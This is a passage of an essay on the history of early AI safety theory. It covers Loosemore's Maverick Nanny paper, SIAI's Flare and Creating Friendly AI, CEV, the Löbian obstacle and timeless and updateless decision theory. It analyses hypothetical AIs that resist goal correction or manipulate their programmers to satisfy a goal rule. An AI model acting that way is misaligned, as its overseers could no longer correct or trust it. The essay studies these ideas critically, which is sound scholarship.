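Leaving out the bad modules also assumes that people have separate good ones, which returns to the 2005 premise. Human kindness often favors family and friends, and parents can become aggressive because they love their children. Later researchers who start from the human case treat this as a hard problem. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* asks which social instincts an AGI designer should copy, how they work in people, and what role, if any, they should play in a machine, and concedes that its answers are in great need of scrutiny. A summary of an updated series on the subject, *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, traces all human motivations, including the kind ones, to evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The series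 treats designing an artificial counterpart as critical to safety and still unsolved.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways rather than pursuing their own long-term goals as hard as they can. Such systems could be safe with motivations that are more flawed and less human-like.

### The Maverick Nanny

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) mostly discusses other people's designs. The title refers to a scenario from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore presented the paper in March 2014 at a Stanford University symposium on safe motivational systems, which would have been an ideal occasion to describe one.

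He argued that people who tell such stories assume a particular kind of machine, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge as explicit statements and has explicit goals. It also has a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the machine prefers it, and it acts to maximize the expected value of that number.

Loosemore argued that any machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short. The story only works if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a mistake caused by a design error. The machine must therefore treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of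 Logical Infallibility. He thought that no coherent mind could live with the contradiction, and that the machine would notice it and redesign itself to be safe. This revives the hope from 2005 that a badly designed AI would repair its own motivations once it understood them.

Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of this argument on LessWrong in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers wanted, probably better than they did, but argued that understanding a wish is different from caring about it. The programmers have to write the AI's goals before it is smart enough to help them, and it will then pursue what they wrote. They could tell it to do what they meant, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and they could get it wrong.

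A reader of Loosemore's paper gave an example. Suppose the programmers want benevolence and define it as B001, when the right definition would have been B002. The AI may work out that its programmers wish they had written B002, but it will only switch if something in B001 gives it a reason to.

This reply seems right, and it removes the contradiction. The machine can doubt all its beliefs about the world, including its belief that the drip will maximise pleasure. If the programmers object that people will hate the drip, the machine may learn something useful about people. But if they object that pleasure was the wrong goal, it learns about the programmers' own goals, which it has no reason to adopt unless its makers gave it one. Another reader argued that a machine can be good at pursuing a wrong ultimate goal, whereas a wrong belief tends to hinder it.

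Loosemore made one good reply in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version he posted on LessWrong in 2015. He asked why the machine would go so badly wrong only on this occasion. A machine that ignored such glaring evidence would probably have been doing so throughout its "childhood", and would never have become superintelligent. This reply works against a machine that is confused about what pleasure is, but not against one that has the wrong goal and otherwise thinks clearly. As Bensinger pointed out, getting smarter helps with nearly any goal, while being friendly helps with hardly any, so such a machine would have good reason to correct its reasoning as it grew up, but not its goal.

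Loosemore also caught his opponents using words loosely. An FAQ by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI said that a machine with "motivations of benevolence towards humanity" might rewire people to be happy in jars. Loosemore found it absurd to call such a machine benevolent, and one of his harshest critics in the comments agreed that the word was a bad choice. An easy fix is to describe only the programmers as benevolent.

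It is less clear that anyone held the doctrine Loosemore was attacking. When a reader protested that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not believe it, Loosemore cited a conversation at the symposium in the comments on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a part of the same essay. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's targets, had apparently accepted "without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. Readers had only Loosemore's word for this, and agreeing that a machine will not question its goals is easily mistaken for agreeing that it thinks it cannot be wrong.

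Not everyone dismissed the paper. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, recalled missing its point at first, like many others, partly because Loosemore said people were assuming an AI architecture that Sotala knew they were not. After long discussions in a Facebook group on AI safety, Sotala understood the point and judged it important. This suggests that the paper contained more than its critics found in it, but that Loosemore had not made it easy to find.

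### Readers ask for the details

The 2014 paper describes Loosemore's alternative, now called Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in four bullet points and a paragraph or two. Its atoms contain active machinery, adjust themselves to satisfy weak constraints, and need not represent anything in particular. According to the bullet on motivation, the motivation system "would be expected to" use the same mechanism as the thinking, so it would take a great deal of context into account and have no single point of failure. The description includes no equations or simulation, and it doesn't explain what a constraint for empathy would look like or how an engineer would put one in. The 2011 email had contained about as much detail.

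As evidence that swarm relaxation systems work, Loosemore counted about seven billion of them, namely people, and no human-level logical AIs. This is a fair argument that such systems can be intelligent, but it can't show that they are safe, because he had said himself in 2011 that humans were not safe.

The longer version from 2015 adds that nobody had built a swarm relaxation AGI and that there was "little or no research" into using the idea for a whole AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the website's confident "our research indicates". The essay still ends by predicting that these systems will be "inherently stable in a way that is barely understood today".

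In his longer answers to readers' questions about the essay, Loosemore described how an AI might check a plan. It would first check whether the plan gave people choices or forced something on them. If there was any hint of objections, it would consult everybody on Earth, and it would drop the plan if anyone objected or if people couldn't understand it. This is the most concrete piece of design in the series, and it was useful because readers could identify its flaws. The AI needs the human concept of forcing people, including awkward cases such as manipulation by text alone. And if it looks for plans that people will say they understand, it may well find plans that are good at fooling them.

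Loosemore replied that swarm systems avoid such traps. He said a concept like manipulation consists of a huge number of weak links to other concepts, such as deception and harm, so an AI with a friendly motivation would recognise manipulation without anyone having to define it. He also said two minds built this way could always merge their concepts without bad surprises later. The reader suspected that the errors in all those links might be strongly correlated, the same difficulty as with the 1,000 constraints.

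Someone else asked for the mathematics behind the claim that there would be no surprises. Loosemore said he was "still working on" the proof and would have published it if he had finished. He expected it to resemble proofs in statistical mechanics, where physicists derive the behaviour of a gas from its huge number of molecules. In another comment he had written that with weak constraints "you CANNOT have mathematical assurances" of correct behaviour, apart from some general talk about large populations. Perhaps that general talk was the proof he had in mind, but it would be much weaker than a promise of no surprises.

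When a reader asked how values fit into such a system, Loosemore wrote that there were "no really good readings I can send you" and that he ought to write one. In the meantime he recommended a 1986 introduction to neural networks. He was trying to write a book on how AI systems give meaning to their symbols, but he "might never get around to it", and the discussion had added at least two more papers to the pile he had to write. Asked what would happen if designers got friendliness only 90% right, he gave his "feeling (as a designer of AGI motivation systems)" that beyond a certain point the system would stabilise itself. In 2005 he had spoken as a cognitive scientist, and ten years later readers still had to rely on his credentials for the most important step in his argument.

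He deserves credit for admitting in the comments that the proof was unfinished and that the readings did not exist. But people who read only the essay would have seen the claim "inherently stable" without those caveats.

No formal model, code or test results for the motivation system seem to have come out since. Loosemore and Goertzel's 2012 chapter does not supply them, because it is about whether human-level AGI would quickly lead to something far more intelligent. They argued that it probably would, which makes the missing design matter more, since people would have less time to correct a bad one.

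The best label for this promise is "replaced by something else". Loosemore owed readers a design and evidence that it was stable, but he mainly published a critique of his opponents' designs. The four bullet points leave out nearly everything an engineer would need, so "written up in part" is a weaker label. No later text seems to supply the separate argument that any AGI must divide intellect from motivation, so it counts as abandoned. Even if his critique were entirely correct, it would only show that one kind of AI is less dangerous than people feared. To show that his own kind was safe, he had to describe it, as Hibbard, who disagreed with SIAI just as strongly, did for a design of his own.

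## Which parts of Friendly AI theory were written up?

Like Loosemore, SIAI owed its readers a design for a safe AI and a reason to think it would stay safe. It published far more than he did. Between 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a nearly book-length work on how to build a Friendly AI, an essay on what such an AI should aim at, and a long run of blog posts on what "right" means. The mathematics of an AI that keeps its goals as it rewrites itself did not appear in those years, though in 2004 Yudkowsky had thought this was one of the easier parts.

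### The quarrel over Flare

In September 2000, Yudkowsky said he was taking some time off from a paper called *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write "a small subpaper" about Friendly AI. He announced the result the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The subpaper had taken eight months and grown to 740 kilobytes, about twice the length of the rest of the paper.

Some readers on the Extropians list wanted to discuss Flare, the programming language that SIAI hoped to use for its AI. Nobody had written a specification for it. Adrian Tymes had read Yudkowsky's earlier plan for reaching the Singularity, in which Flare had an important part. He found it hard to see how Flare solved the problems it was credited with solving, "yet the plan assumes that Flare has solved them". This is a general problem with promissory arguments, because other conclusions soon depend on them. Brian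 Atkins, a director of SIAI, replied that Flare was "not absolutely necessary" and that SIAI would probably start coding its AI in Python late that year.

Tymes had also offered to write some of the code, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until his notes were ready. Yudkowsky now apologised for giving the impression that this would take a couple of weeks. He explained that SIAI's only full-time worker was busy with Friendly AI. He could work quickly when somebody had a use for the answer. When Goertzel once asked how to make his company's Webmind system friendly, Yudkowsky wrote him a paper with diagrams in about a week, but Webmind went out of business soon afterward.

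On 23 April, Matthew Gingell asked what Flare could do that justified inventing a new language. Its main idea was annotation, attaching extra information to pieces of a program, which Gingell considered trivial and old. Yudkowsky answered that he had found several basic design patterns that no existing language provided, and that specifying Flare would take only a small fragment of the cognitive science needed to specify an AI. He saw no reason for Gingell to form an opinion yet, "rather than waiting on further information". Gingell replied that Yudkowsky still hadn't said what an annotation was, and that anyone who wanted to "keep playing visionary" should "get used to answering questions about the vision".

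Yudkowsky replied the next day that he was happy to answer questions about Friendly AI, which he had now written up. About Flare, he said he could tell Gingell only as much as Gingell was willing to assume was "not stupid". He added that there would always be plenty he hadn't got to yet, and suggested that people discuss what he had documented.

Yudkowsky had some reason to be annoyed, because he had just published 740 kilobytes of the material people had been asking for, and they were complaining about a different document. But while declining to discuss Flare, he also claimed that it contained ideas the designers of every other language had missed. Gingell could not test that claim, and the request to wait included no date.

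After a three-month wait, SIAI released some preliminary documents on 16 July, which the announcement *PROJ: Flare* described as informal and quickly written. They showed that Flare would represent programs and data in XML, a format that wraps each piece of information in labelled tags. Samantha Atkins attacked this choice the next day. Yudkowsky replied that Flare needed XML's tree structure, in which every node can carry extra information, and that the angle brackets mattered only when saving or displaying a file. The rough description had led within a day to a technical disagreement that a programmer could follow, after three months of argument about whether Flare was a good idea had produced very little.

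SIAI formally launched the project a week later under a volunteer leader, Dmitriy Myshkin, whose acceptance Yudkowsky forwarded in *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001). *Goals of Flare* (2001) said that "Earth needs Flare" and that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Another project page, *proj overview* (2001), gave late August as the hoped-for date for the first line of code. Atkins had called Flare optional in April, but in August Yudkowsky called it "necessary" in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), though not the be-all and end-all of AI.

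Flare seems never to have become a working language. SIAI officially cancelled the project in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, with the design only partly written up. This did little harm, since Flare was a tool and SIAI could have used Python instead. Abandoning partly written documents about safety did more harm.

### Creating Friendly AI

SIAI released Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June 2001, after two months of public comment. It runs to nearly 280 pages, including a 46-page glossary. It opens with praise from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler.

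Yudkowsky first rules out relying on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because that stops working once the AI improves itself. He also says designers should assume that they can't restrain it by force. The AI therefore has to have the right goals, and the people who specify those goals will make mistakes. He defines a perfect Friendly AI as one that does the friendly thing even if one of its programmers is wrong about what that is, and a "truly perfect" one as one that does so even if all of them are wrong.

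An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction. If its goal is to maximise smiles, it can foresee that changing the goal would lead to fewer smiles, so it won't let anyone change it. Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described this as the first problem he had worked on. He needed a goal that people could correct and that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself.

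His solution was to treat the programmers' statements as evidence about the AI's goal, rather than as the goal itself. He called this external reference semantics. Suppose a programmer tells the AI to keep people smiling, and the AI becomes 80% confident that smiles are its goal. Later the programmer objects to a plan for producing smiles with drugs. If that objection is twenty times as likely when smiles are not the goal, the AI's confidence should drop to about 17%. The AI has no motive to resist the objection, because it is evidence about what the AI's goal was all along.

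Two further layers deal with errors that all the programmers share. In shaper/anchor semantics, the AI examines what caused the programmers to make their moral statements. It might find that some came from a wish to be fair and others from prejudice, and give less weight to those that came from prejudice. In causal validity semantics, the AI also examines the causes of its own design. If part of its goal system exists because somebody mistyped a line of code, the AI can recognise that its makers would not endorse this cause.

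The basic idea was good. Years later, Stuart Russell and others built mathematical models of machines that accept correction because they are uncertain about what people want. The weak point is the rule that connects the evidence to the goal. The AI is certain of this rule, so more evidence doesn't help if the rule is wrong. For example, if the rule defines the goal as whatever the programmers will end up approving of, the AI could satisfy it by manipulating them. The April version had a section called "The secret actual definition of Friendliness", which took up 8 of its 740 kilobytes, and by June the word "secret" had been removed from the title.

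In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Bill Hibbard (2005) recalled that the short guidelines SIAI published alongside the book relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. An AI would need to know what these words mean to decide which of its makers' beliefs to keep.

Several papers fulfilled the promise to write up Friendly AI theory. But *Creating Friendly AI* gives only part of an argument that an AI built to its design would be benevolent, because the hardest judgments in that design depend on words that a programmer could not yet turn into code.

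Yudkowsky soon stopped defending *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2004 he wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close", although he could still see the foundations of his newer view in it. He also complained that everything he had tried to write in the past three years, which included the book, no longer matched his thinking by the time he published it. He didn't identify in that essay which parts of the old design had failed, though readers who had studied the book closely would probably have wanted to know. In autumn 2008, in blog posts about his early mistakes, he wrote that his more general fault had been to go ahead as long as he saw no proof of danger, when he should have waited until he had positive reason to think it was safe.

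### What CEV proposed

The 2004 essay was about what a Friendly AI should do once somebody knew how to build one. Yudkowsky first called its proposal collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and the paper extends this idea to the future of humanity.

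The AI would take what it knows about people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Three measures tell it how far to trust the answer:

- Spread is how unpredictable the answer is. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain about getting the banana and also about not getting it.
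- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are today.

The AI would then look for wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree. It should be much readier to listen to a "no" than to a "yes". If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it might be quite a good reason to stop somebody from destroying all the cheesecakes.

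Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure that would determine what procedure humanity would prefer and then replace itself with that one. This is why he rejected the more liberal-sounding plan of giving all individuals their own extrapolated wish. A collective procedure could still hand power to individuals, but separate individual procedures could not change the rules between them, so any mistake the programmers had made in those rules would be permanent. The AI was meant to shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic or if people turned out not to want CEV at all.

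### What CEV left out

Yudkowsky openly leaves out the central step, which is how the AI gets from its knowledge of Fred's brain to Fred's volition. He says the AI does "something complicated" but gives no procedure. An ordinary programmer who tried to write one, he says, would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", so a generally intelligent AI would have to learn to do it.

The essay is also vague about how to combine people's wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, which would require each member of the minority to count at least six times as much as each member of the majority. The essay gives no formula for how much strength should add or muddle subtract, so two people who accept all of it could still compute opposite results. Yudkowsky also had not solved a problem of circularity. The AI predicts the future to decide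 what to do, but its actions will be one of the main influences on that future.

Yudkowsky gave only a few paragraphs to the Last Judge, a safeguard the programmers might appoint to look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. He didn't know whether the theory required one, and noted that every good future contains something that would horrify people now, so a judge might veto a good outcome for bad reasons. He wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, "which I may or may not have time to write", but no such essay seems to have followed.

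Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for goals that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident. CEV is a proposal for only the second. He called the third the hard part. He thought the first was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" but didn't explain why.

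In the essay's first paragraph, Yudkowsky predicts that it will not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, and an update adds that this took two days. Later readers tended to take this as a withdrawal of the whole essay. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately.

Yudkowsky did explain the change, which was fairly narrow. He had mixed up two questions, how to choose a starting procedure and what would make a nice place to live. The rules requiring broad agreement belonged to the second. If they also governed the starting procedure, people would need a near-impossible consensus to improve on the programmers' first attempt. A critic can respond to a correction like that, but it is harder to know what to do with his next remark, that for all he knew he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. He did not scrap it, and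 in December 2008 he was still sending readers to the essay, but he published no revised version. The fuller paper that the wiki recommends is by Nick Tarleton.

CEV was therefore only partly written up, but it was definite enough for Hibbard to raise two good, specific objections to the proposal itself. He argued that people's extrapolated volitions might not converge, in which case the AI would switch itself off and somebody less careful would build another. He also asked what would motivate the AI while it was still learning what humanity wanted.

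In Hibbard's simpler design, a machine would learn to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into a single score that gives heavy weight to the future, and learn whatever behaviour raised the score over the long run. The CEV essay mocks ideas of this type, saying that an AI trained to make people smile may cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this assumes a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at telling people from dolls. His reply has the same weakness as Loosemore's in the Maverick Nanny dispute, because the AI could see the difference and still have a goal that the dolls satisfy.

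### Could anyone prove an AI friendly?

By 2005, SIAI's documents described a plan to build an AI together with a mathematical proof that its main goal would never change. Hibbard found this interesting, but he also noticed the most important gap, writing that SIAI "has not published any details about this plan".

Hibbard then argued that SIAI's approach couldn't work. He cited Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He added Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human being, and concluded that an AI simple enough for SIAI's proof would be too weak to matter.

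The first half doesn't show what he wanted. Gödel's theorem implies that some statements can't be proved, but it leaves open whether "this particular program keeps its goal" is one of them. Programmers do prove things about particular programs, and they can choose to write programs that make the proof easier. Penrose's argument depends on the assumption that human mathematicians can see that whatever system describes their own reasoning is consistent, and most logicians who have written about it reject that assumption.

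Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made the general claim in a 2006 blog post called *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. He argued from the limits on what anyone can prove about powerful algorithms, and he included the argument in the post itself. But the post was short, and its argument was not a theorem that other mathematicians had checked. The reply to Hibbard also applies here, because a limit on proofs about powerful algorithms in general does not rule out a proof about a particular algorithm designed with that proof in mind.

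In the middle of the decade, the critics had published weak arguments that the proof was impossible, but SIAI had published no argument that it was possible, so readers could judge the critics' case more easily than SIAI's.

### Positions without reasons

By December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson had been debating a hard takeoff for weeks, and Yudkowsky thought Hanson had misunderstood his views. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he listed fourteen positions "without justifying them". He said he was very reluctant to do this, but that they could discuss justification once everyone was clear what the positions were.

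That is reasonable in a long argument, and the title states it openly. Some of the positions were about the danger of an AI built without deep insight, and the published case for that danger has its own history. The most interesting position for Friendly AI was about stability: a Friendly AI should change itself only in ways guaranteed to preserve its values, using "strong techniques" that would survive a billion modifications in a row.

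He wanted a guarantee because small risks add up over many changes. If each change carries an independent risk of corrupting the AI's values, then a 99% chance of keeping them intact through a billion changes requires a risk per change of about one in a hundred billion. Testing could not establish a risk that low; only something like a proof could. He doesn't say in the post what the techniques are or whether anyone had found them.

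Several commenters had lost patience. One, posting as AGI Researcher, wrote that this had been "the party line back in 2004" and that there had been no visible progress since. Another reader asked what would count as progress, and suggested that a quarter of a million monthly page views for Overcoming Bias might. A third said AGI Researcher was probably thinking of the CEV essay, which its author had marked as obsolete without later reporting any progress on the theory. A commenter in the same discussion compared a secret theory of Friendliness to the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, saying it "doesn't do any good if you keep it secret" unless Yudkowsky was supremely confident of building the first AI himself.

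The comparison is good, though it assumes there was a secret. A reader in 2008 couldn't tell whether SIAI was withholding a theory or had no more theory to publish, and the two cases call for very different reactions.

Yudkowsky mainly answered that he had already given his reasons elsewhere. His posts on fake utility functions and on metaethics explained why programmers should not write their own values into an AI. When a reader asked why any AI should take off at all, he recommended going back to the articles on cascades, recursion and hard takeoff. After one exchange, he wrote that he was beginning to think the whole theory was too large to communicate to casual students.

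That exchange was with a commenter, Tim, who had objected that software has been improving itself for decades without any explosion. A program might learn to speed up loops, apply this to its own code, and then have nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point when discussing compilers, and suggested that Tim had read it and forgotten the source. Tim answered that his own essay was nine months older. He also noticed that Yudkowsky had edited the post's claim that at some point an AI "becomes able to improve itself" to read "(sustainably, strongly) improve itself". The new wording does answer the objection, but readers today won't find the sentence Tim was criticizing on the page.

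Phil Goetz, whom Yudkowsky had accused of the same forgetfulness, said that he raised old objections because he had read the earlier analysis and found it unconvincing. He was right to distinguish forgetting an argument from rejecting it, since a pointer to an earlier post shows that an argument exists, but the reader still has to check whether it works. Yudkowsky's answer was partly true for the list as a whole. The reasons for not hard-coding the programmers' values were in print, but the reasons for believing in a technique that survives a billion modifications had not been published.

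A later commenter on the same page complained that the project's goal was still unspecified, and that anyone who asked about it got "documents dated 2004" whose author had already called them obsolete.

### Two attempts at metaethics

The metaethics posts were the most substantial item Yudkowsky pointed to. Metaethics asks what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. CEV requires some answer to these questions, because an AI that extrapolates people's morality has to extrapolate the right thing.

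Yudkowsky published the series on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008 and reached its main thesis in late July with *The Meaning of Right*. He argued that when people call something right, they refer to a particular, very complicated set of considerations, such as life, happiness, freedom and fairness, together with the ways people revise their views when they argue. In his view this set is fixed, so if a pill made everyone want to commit murder, murder would become popular but would still be wrong. Other minds could have quite different standards. He imagined a species that cares about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turn out to be the prime numbers. The pebble sorters would not be mistaken about what is right, only interested in something else.

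This fully answered the question he had set himself, so it counts as written up. Many readers had trouble distinguishing it from relativism or ordinary moral realism, but they could argue about which it was because they had the text. It helps with one of CEV's puzzles by explaining why an AI should aim at what people's moral reasoning is about, and not at whatever they want after somebody has tampered with them. It doesn't supply the "something complicated", because knowing that "right" refers to a fixed set of considerations isn't enough to write the set down, let alone to write a program that finds it.

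Luke Muehlhauser joined SIAI as an intern in April 2011. That month, in *Heading Toward: No-Nonsense Metaethics*, he announced a series that would solve the part of metaethics that people could already solve and make progress on the rest.

The first half appeared quickly, in that June's *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*. Muehlhauser argued there that people mean different things by "ought". One person means "would maximise happiness" and another "accords with God's commands". Once speakers say which they mean, whether somebody ought to do something becomes an ordinary question of fact, and metaethicists have nothing left to dispute. He called this austere metaethics. But most people can't say what they mean by "ought". Helping them find out, by studying the mental processes behind their moral judgments, was a separate job that he called empathic metaethics and left for later.

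He never finished the half of the series on empathic metaethics, which is understandable because he was running SIAI by November. The missing part was again the harder one. It was also the half that Friendly AI needed, since CEV exists because nobody can state exactly what "ought" means.

### The mathematics arrives

SIAI held its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection in November 2012. In April 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, announced that it would shift effort from public outreach to the mathematics of Friendly AI. That June, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released an early draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. It was the first detailed public treatment of the problem that Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward nine years earlier.

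It considers an AI that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, using some set of axioms T. The AI would like to build a successor that is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check in advance everything the successor will ever do, because the successor is supposed to think of things that it can't. So it has to reason generally:

1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
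2. If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The argument fails at the second step. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when it can already prove X. The AI therefore can't trust its own axioms in general. It can trust them only about conclusions it has already reached itself, which makes the successor useless.

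One obvious way around this is for the AI to use stronger axioms than its successor, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each successor must use weaker axioms than the one before. An AI that planned on a billion modifications would have to start a billion levels up, and each improvement would leave it a little less able to trust its successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found methods that avoid this descent in their simple models. They said that these methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and that nobody yet had a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AI would have to.

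Löb's theorem is closely related to Gödel's. Hibbard drew the wrong conclusion from Gödel in 2005, but he was right that SIAI would have to deal with results of that kind. If SIAI had published the details of its plan then, someone might have found the real difficulty years sooner. The paper easily meets Dai's standard. A logician can check every step, and several went on to propose other ways around the obstacle.

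SIAI partly wrote up what it had promised. It had described a proof about an AI, and it published an account of why the simplest version of that proof fails. Yudkowsky's confidence in 2004 was misplaced. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize public communication and policy over research because it thought alignment work, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time.

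## How did timeless decision theory get from promise to paper?

Readers also spent years asking Yudkowsky for timeless decision theory, which he eventually published. In 2009 he said he had solved a famous puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A long manuscript followed in 2010 and a formal paper in 2017. Before the manuscript came out, readers argued about whether the theory existed, tried to guess what was in it, and in one case invented a rival theory.

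### One box or two

The puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Omega, a being that predicts people extremely well, sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is closed. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has now gone, and you have to choose.

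Under causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular theory among specialists, you should choose the act with the best effects. Your choice can't affect what is already in box B. If p is the probability that B is full, taking B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so someone who follows CDT takes both, whatever p is. But if Omega is right 99% of the time, people who take only B average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000.

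Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, so you take one box. But EDT seems to give the wrong answer in a case where smoking is harmless and a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. People who enjoy smoking would lose nothing by it, yet under EDT they should apparently abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene.

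Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends taking one box and smoking. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) explains his answer with two imaginary calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Suppose you know exactly how each was built and set up. Under the usual rules for causal diagrams, you can then learn nothing new about the Venus display from the Mars display. But if you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you know what the other shows, long before light could travel between them. Yudkowsky solved this by giving the answer to 123 × 456 its own place in the diagram, with arrows from it to both displays.

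He then treated a decision the same way. If Omega predicts your choice by running the same computation you use to decide, the result of that computation has one arrow to your action and another to Omega's prediction. Under TDT, you choose as if you were setting the result. Setting it to "one box" gets you $1,000,000, and setting it to "both" gets you $1,000. Nothing travels back in time, just as nothing travels from Mars to Venus. The cancer gene doesn't run the computation you use to decide, so under TDT you can smoke.

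As a formula, the agent picks the action A that gives the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how good each outcome is. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". Everything else in the formula is standard, but somebody has to say how to work out what would follow if a computation had a different result from the one it actually has. That is a strange thing to ask, rather like asking what the world would be like if 123 × 456 were 56,089.

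### A solution too long for the margin

In a January 2008 blog post about Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky declined to give his own analysis because it was "Way too long a story, even by my standards". In 2009 he called the problem "solved", comparing it to the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he also considered solved, and mentioned a few leftovers, including "some matters of mathematical representation". He said explaining the solution would take a series of posts, and repeated his offer to write it up as a PhD thesis if a university would let him skip the classes.

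Readers suggested that he publish it as a book and use the book to apply for a degree, or try a British university that required no coursework. Someone else said that people had made such suggestions on SL4 several times without success. The offer was odd, because a thesis takes longer to write than an article, and he didn't need a university's permission to put an article on his own website.

He revealed more that July in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. His theory handled Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver who is expert at reading faces finds you dying in the desert. The driver will take you to town only if you are going to pay $100 on arrival. A CDT agent dies because it knows it won't pay once it is safe and the driver sees this, whereas a TDT agent would pay and so lives.

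He then set out some problems that he couldn't solve:

- Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000 if it predicted that you would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin comes up heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $499,500 on average. Yudkowsky was sure that a rational agent should pay, but a TDT agent already knows that the coin came up heads and that paying will just cost it $1,000.
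- Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, which is better for everyone in the new group. But another majority can undercut that deal too, and so on forever.
- TDT only worked when the other agents' choices depended on yours in a simple way. If their choices depend on how yours depends on theirs, the reasoning goes round in circles, and he could break the circle only when the agents' positions were symmetrical.

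He was posting these because somebody on SIAI's summer project had asked for a piece of Friendly AI research that an outsider could take on. Outsiders who did so had to assume that a theory for the simple cases existed, which he joked "this margin is unfortunately too small to contain". The joke refers to Pierre de Fermat's note about his last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

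One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before he had published general relativity. Another offered to write up the background material so that Yudkowsky would only have to explain the new part. On the PhD, a reader told him bluntly that nobody would offer him one and he would have to ask. Even without the theory, readers helped a little by recognising the pie puzzle as a standard problem in cooperative game theory, called an empty core, though they knew of no really good solution.

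### Dai writes his own

Dai stopped waiting on 13 August and posted an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His theory combined ideas from the forum with some of his own and became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input, such as "the coin came up heads", and must return an output. The world contains other programs that call this algorithm, including the one Omega uses to predict it. The algorithm should return the output that makes all those programs run best overall, weighted by the importance it assigns to each. It never revises its starting probabilities in response to the input, which is why the theory is called updateless.

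UDT solves the coin problem. In Dai's version, an AI starts with $100. On heads, Omega asks for the $100, and on tails, it pays $10,000 to an AI that it predicts would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays ends up with nothing half the time and $10,100 the other half, for an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses always ends up with $100. UDT compares these averages even after the coin has come up heads, so it pays.

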